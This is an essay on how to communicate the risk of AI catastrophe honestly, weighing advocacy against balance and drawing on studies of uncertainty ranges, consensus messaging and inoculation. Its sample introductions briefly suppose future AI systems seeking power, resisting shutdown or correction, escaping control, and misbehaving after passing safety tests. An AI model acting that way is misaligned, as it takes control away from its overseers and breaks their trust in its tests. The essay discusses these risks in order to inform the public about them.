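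In 2020 Michael Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues published five rules for communicating evidence in the journal *Nature*. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, summarise them roughly as follows:

- Inform people's choices without pushing them toward one.
- Give the benefits and harms of each option, while respecting the weight of the evidence.
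- Say how uncertain the evidence is.
- Say how good the evidence is.
- Pre-empt misinformation and misunderstandings.

An estimate's uncertainty is different from the quality of the evidence behind it. A large survey can measure AI researchers' median estimate of extinction risk quite precisely, but that median may still be poor evidence about the risk itself, because nobody can check whether these researchers are good at predicting extinction.

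An attempt to inform, unlike an attempt to persuade, succeeds when people understand the evidence, even if they then reach a conclusion the communicator dislikes. Freiberger and Thomas (2023), in *Be clear, be trustworthy*, advise writers to focus on deserving trust, since they can't expect to receive it. Egger, in *No attempts at persuasion, just plain honest information*, warns that researchers lose trust when they seem to be pursuing their own mission.

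### The argument for advocacy

People who think the danger is grave have a serious reason to reject the first rule, because in an emergency getting people to act matters more than giving them a balanced account. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Someone who agrees with him may feel that a text has failed if readers think about the risk but do nothing.

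Trippenbach and colleagues add the political argument that politicians respond to problems voters consider important. When voters rank a problem low, as they did AI in 2025, lobbyists and institutions have more influence over the outcome. On this view, a neutral communicator leaves the decision to the technology industry. Trippenbach and colleagues cite campaigns that put civil rights, climate and gun rights on the political agenda.

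However, people in a burning building can usually see the smoke, whereas informed people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone on the other side could use the same argument. A person who believes that AI will soon cure major diseases may think that exaggerating its safety would save millions of lives. If both sides exaggerate, the public can't easily correct for either.

*Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* accepts that distorting information for a good end could be justified in principle, but doubts that communicators can tell when it is. During the COVID-19 pandemic, critics accused health leaders of making misleading claims about masks to protect supplies, and the backlash suggested a loss of trust that could do lasting damage. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, roughly a third of 763 vaccine-hesitant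 people said scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical, and most of that third thought key information was missing. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so these answers are only weak evidence of what made them more sceptical.

Advocates can avoid much of this conflict by arguing openly. Kerr and colleagues note that a message could include everything the rules recommend and still urge a course of action. For example, a campaign group could give a fair account of the evidence and then write, "We think governments should pause the largest training runs." Readers could then accept the account and reject the recommendation, which they couldn't do if the group had left out the evidence against its view.

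### What balance costs

Kerr and colleagues tested the rules in two British experiments. In one, 1,959 adults not vaccinated against COVID-19 read either a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service's website or a balanced version that followed the rules. In the other, 1,034 adults read about a new nuclear power station in either a text based on government policy documents or a balanced version. Participants rated their trust in the information from 1 to 7.

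| Subject | Trust in persuasive text | Trust in balanced text | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 5.28 | 5.39, no clear difference | No clear difference in intention to get vaccinated |
| Nuclear power | 4.70 | 4.92 | More support for the station after the persuasive text |

In both experiments, people who began with a negative view of the subject trusted the balanced text more. The persuasive text did slightly better only among the most enthusiastic vaccine supporters, about 14% of that sample. A balanced text about AI risk may therefore earn the most trust from people who doubt the risk, who are often the people campaigners most want to reach.

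The nuclear result suggests that balance can also reduce support. However, there was no control group that read neither text, so the persuasive text may have raised support or the balanced one may have lowered it. Both persuasive texts also argued in favour of something, and a warning might have different effects.

### Objections with and without answers

A one-sided message leaves out objections, while a two-sided message mentions them and may also answer them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports the results of Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis comparing these approaches.

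| Two-sided message, compared with a one-sided one | Studies | Correlation with persuasion | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the objections | 42 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Mentions them without answering | 65 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

On a 100-point attitude scale with a standard deviation of 20, messages that raise objections and answer them gain about 3 points over messages that omit them, while messages that raise objections without answering them lose about 2. So on average, advocates who have good answers gain nothing by hiding the objections. Other honest habits also seem to help a little. Messages were more persuasive when they stated their conclusion openly (a correlation of about 0.10), named their sources (0.07) and spelled out their reasoning (0.14).

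The 2-point loss mainly affects people who are trying to inform. Experts disagree about whether faults in today's AI systems will give enough warning of worse ones, so a fair writer can't present either answer as settled. The resulting text may persuade fewer people, which is a failure only if the writer meant to persuade them.

### Numbers for uncertainty

Scientists often fear that they will lose trust if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this. In one text, an official report put UK unemployment at 1,484,000 people. Some participants also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the combined effects in units of d, compared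 with no mention of uncertainty.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03, not significant |
| An explicit statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article, in which adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants and found that a range may slightly reduce trust in a number but doesn't affect trust in its source.

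Estimates of AI risk vary much more than estimates of the unemployment rate, so the closest comparison is an online experiment about a change in unemployment. It reported a fall of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Although the top of the range was more than 12 times the bottom, including the range had no significant effect on trust in the number. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI was about 8 times the superforecasters'. That gap, however, reflects disagreement between people rather than the limits of a measurement, and Kerr and colleagues' 2022 paper notes that conflicting information has lowered credibility in some experiments.

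In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) makes the more basic objection that Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to the claim, although no data support it. A writer can partly meet this objection by giving several people's estimates and calling them judgments. The time frame also has to be clear. Hubinger's figure was for the next decade, but Shendruk restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

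### Consensus messages without a consensus

Climate campaigners often tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested this message on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). The message considerably improved people's knowledge of what scientists think (d = 0.47), but barely changed their own beliefs (d = 0.06 to 0.10) and didn't directly increase support for public action. It worked better on people less familiar with it.

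Consensus messages may also provoke reactance, the anger and mental counter-arguing people experience when someone seems to be limiting their freedom to decide. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* describes a test of messages about vaccine safety. One version tried to reduce reactance by acknowledging that public opinion was divided. People who perceived more agreement among scientists were more supportive of vaccination, but the researchers found no evidence that the perception caused the support.

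The main problem in communicating the risk of AI catastrophe is that experts have no equivalent of the 97% consensus among climate scientists. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction or a similar loss of power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

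*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat. Part of its evidence is that 38% of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but the other 62% saw a smaller chance. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share who gave at least 10% was as high as 51%, depending on the question. Most researchers may well agree that the risk deserves attention, but a newcomer who reads about a consensus could easily think they consider catastrophe likely.

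Quoting well-known people can have the same effect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eight estimates, from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. All eight are above the surveyed researchers' median of 5%. The estimates are hard to compare because the speakers used different definitions of doom and often gave no time frame.

Chatbots may also give a misleading impression of agreement. When Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published surveys of experts. So someone who asks three chatbots may get similar answers and mistake them for independent opinions.

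Writers can still report agreement if they say what people agree on. For example, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is a majority view about policy and doesn't imply agreement on the probability of catastrophe.

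### Whether inoculation helps people judge for themselves

Blastland and colleagues recommend pre-empting misunderstandings, which is one use of inoculation. But McGuire designed inoculation to make beliefs resist persuasion, and that resistance is good for people only if they can still change their minds when a belief is wrong.

In its favour, inoculation tells people more about the opposing view than they knew before, and gives them practice in arguing back.

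Inoculation studies usually measure success by whether a belief changed, so a student who sees through a bad argument gets the same score as one who ignores a good argument. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should see a doctor once a year. A 2019 Cochrane review of randomised trials found that general health checks have little or no effect on deaths. Students McGuire had successfully inoculated might have been slower to accept that evidence.

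Researchers could test how inoculation affects judgment by inoculating people against attacks on a belief, then showing them two new arguments against it, one sound and one flawed. If people resisted only the flawed argument, inoculation would have improved their judgment, but if they resisted both equally, it would have made them less open to evidence. Until someone runs this test, communicators can limit the danger of this second effect by refuting only specific errors that people on both sides can recognise, and by saying what evidence would count against their own view.

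### Three tests for a technique

Communicators can begin by asking whether they would accept the same technique from the other side. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. They suggest vivid stories of harm from AI, such as a teenager's suicide, "regardless of how common they may be", but acknowledge that such stories can make people overestimate how common these events are. An AI company could do the same with a film about a chatbot that identified a child's rare illness. A campaigner who would call that film misleading should avoid the technique or say how often the harm occurs. But this test isn't enough, because two campaigns could accept each other's misleading techniques, and the public would still be misled.

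Communicators should also check that they have presented the opposing argument in its strong form. For example, the sceptical argument that "developers will see small failures before large ones" is much harder to answer than "the danger comes from films". The best check is to have a capable opponent read and correct the text. Sceptics and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project learned to summarise each other's arguments well, so this is possible, although it took them many hours. The check is less useful when no strong opposing argument exists, as with a fabricated quotation.

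Finally, communicators can ask whether the audience would object to the method if they knew about it. Few people would mind a writer testing several drafts and keeping the clearest, but many would mind a writer choosing a story because it makes a rare event seem common. Trippenbach and colleagues published their reasoning, but most people who see a campaign based on it will never read the paper. Supporters may excuse a method because it helps their side, so it is better to ask people who are undecided or opposed.

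A sincere communicator with a false statistic could pass all three tests, so communicators still have to check their facts.

### A first introduction in 150 words

The following text gives newcomers a one-sided introduction to AI catastrophic risk. Its main figure is the probability in the CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

Some people who build artificial intelligence think it could kill everyone. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hundreds of experts signed a 2023 statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Companies are racing to build machines that outthink people, and nobody knows how to control such machines. The machines may seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and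 may resist being switched off. Companies may say they have the risk under control, but tobacco companies also reassured the public. A single escape could be irreversible, which is a reason for people to ask their representatives to stop the race.

Hubinger did give that estimate, and hundreds of people did sign the statement. But the text omits that Hubinger considers current models low-risk, and it presents a disputed forecast about future systems as certain. The revised version is the same length.

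> Companies train artificial intelligence (AI) systems instead of writing every rule, and some systems have behaved in ways their developers did not intend. Those are facts, but forecasts about stronger systems differ. Some researchers think far more capable systems could resist correction and cause human extinction by pursuing goals nobody chose, even without hating anyone. Others expect developers to find such faults while they are small and to keep control through testing and restricted access. Nobody can calculate the risk, but people have estimated it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% (about 1 in 260) among people with strong forecasting records and 3% (about 1 in 33) among AI experts, whose individual answers ranged from below 0.1% to near certainty. Estimates should rise if systems that pass safety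 tests keep misbehaving afterwards, and fall if developers can reliably predict and prevent failures as systems improve.

The table gives the reason for each change and the subject of the evidence behind it.

| Change | Reason | Subject of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presents both cases together | People who read opposing frames together ended close to those who had read neither, and later read evenly from both sides | Health care |
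| Leaves the sceptics' point unanswered | Experts dispute it, although unanswered objections make a text slightly less persuasive | Many subjects, in O'Keefe's analysis |
| Gives a range instead of one person's figure | A numerical range costs little trust | Mostly unemployment and migration |
| Gives medians in two formats | The public's estimates differed enormously between surveys that used different formats and examples | AI risk |
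| Removes "Experts agree" | Researchers' estimates vary widely | AI risk |
| Adds "without hating anyone" | Refuting an error in advance can help people resist it | Health beliefs and climate change |
| Removes the comparison with tobacco | Attacks on motives can do as much damage as attacks on evidence | Scientific claims |
| Separates fact from forecast | Readers need to know how good the evidence is | The five rules, with no separate test |
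| Says what would change the estimates | Readers can then update as evidence arrives | No direct test |

Only the evidence for using two formats and removing "Experts agree" comes from studies of AI risk. Everything else is inferred from other subjects or is an ethical judgment. The final sentence resembles the Forecasting Research Institute's practice of asking for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. For example, its experts predicted that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be about 52% higher if progress were rapid.

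The revised text leaves out the surveyed researchers' median of 5% because the survey question also covered a permanent loss of power. The text still puts the case for concern first, so a website could show the sceptical case first to half of its visitors. Researchers could then test whether newcomers can explain both cases and recall the range a month later. They could also count how many people finish each version, because fewer may finish the calmer one.

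### When balance or caution misleads

Balance can leave people worse informed when the evidence strongly favours one side. In an experiment in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised their estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. When people then saw a misleading counter-message, the gain was only 0.5 points. An editor who printed both messages would have taught readers almost nothing about what scientists think. Inoculating people beforehand with a general warning preserved about a third of the gain, and a more detailed warning preserved about two thirds.

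For this reason, Blastland and colleagues ask for balance that reflects the weight of the evidence, but people disagree about that weight for AI catastrophe. The revised introduction gives 22 words to the case for concern and 20 to the sceptical case, which could turn out to be too much for either side.

Cautious writers can also understate a danger. In Grace's survey, the researchers' median estimate was 5% but their mean was 16.2%, because some gave very high estimates. A reader who thinks one of these researchers has the right probability, but has no idea which one, should take the mean as their own estimate. A writer who gives only the median to avoid causing alarm would mislead that reader.

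If Christiano is right about the very near term, waiting for experts to agree could also take too long. Weather services, which face a similar problem, publish the probability of a storm and may also issue a warning if the danger passes a threshold. People can then tell the forecast from the advice.

A threshold for AI would depend on the downsides of a precaution as well as on the evidence. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent extinction by AI, and its downsides are 1% as bad as extinction. It would be worth taking if the probability of extinction were above 1%. It would therefore be worth taking at the tournament experts' median estimate of 3%, but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%.
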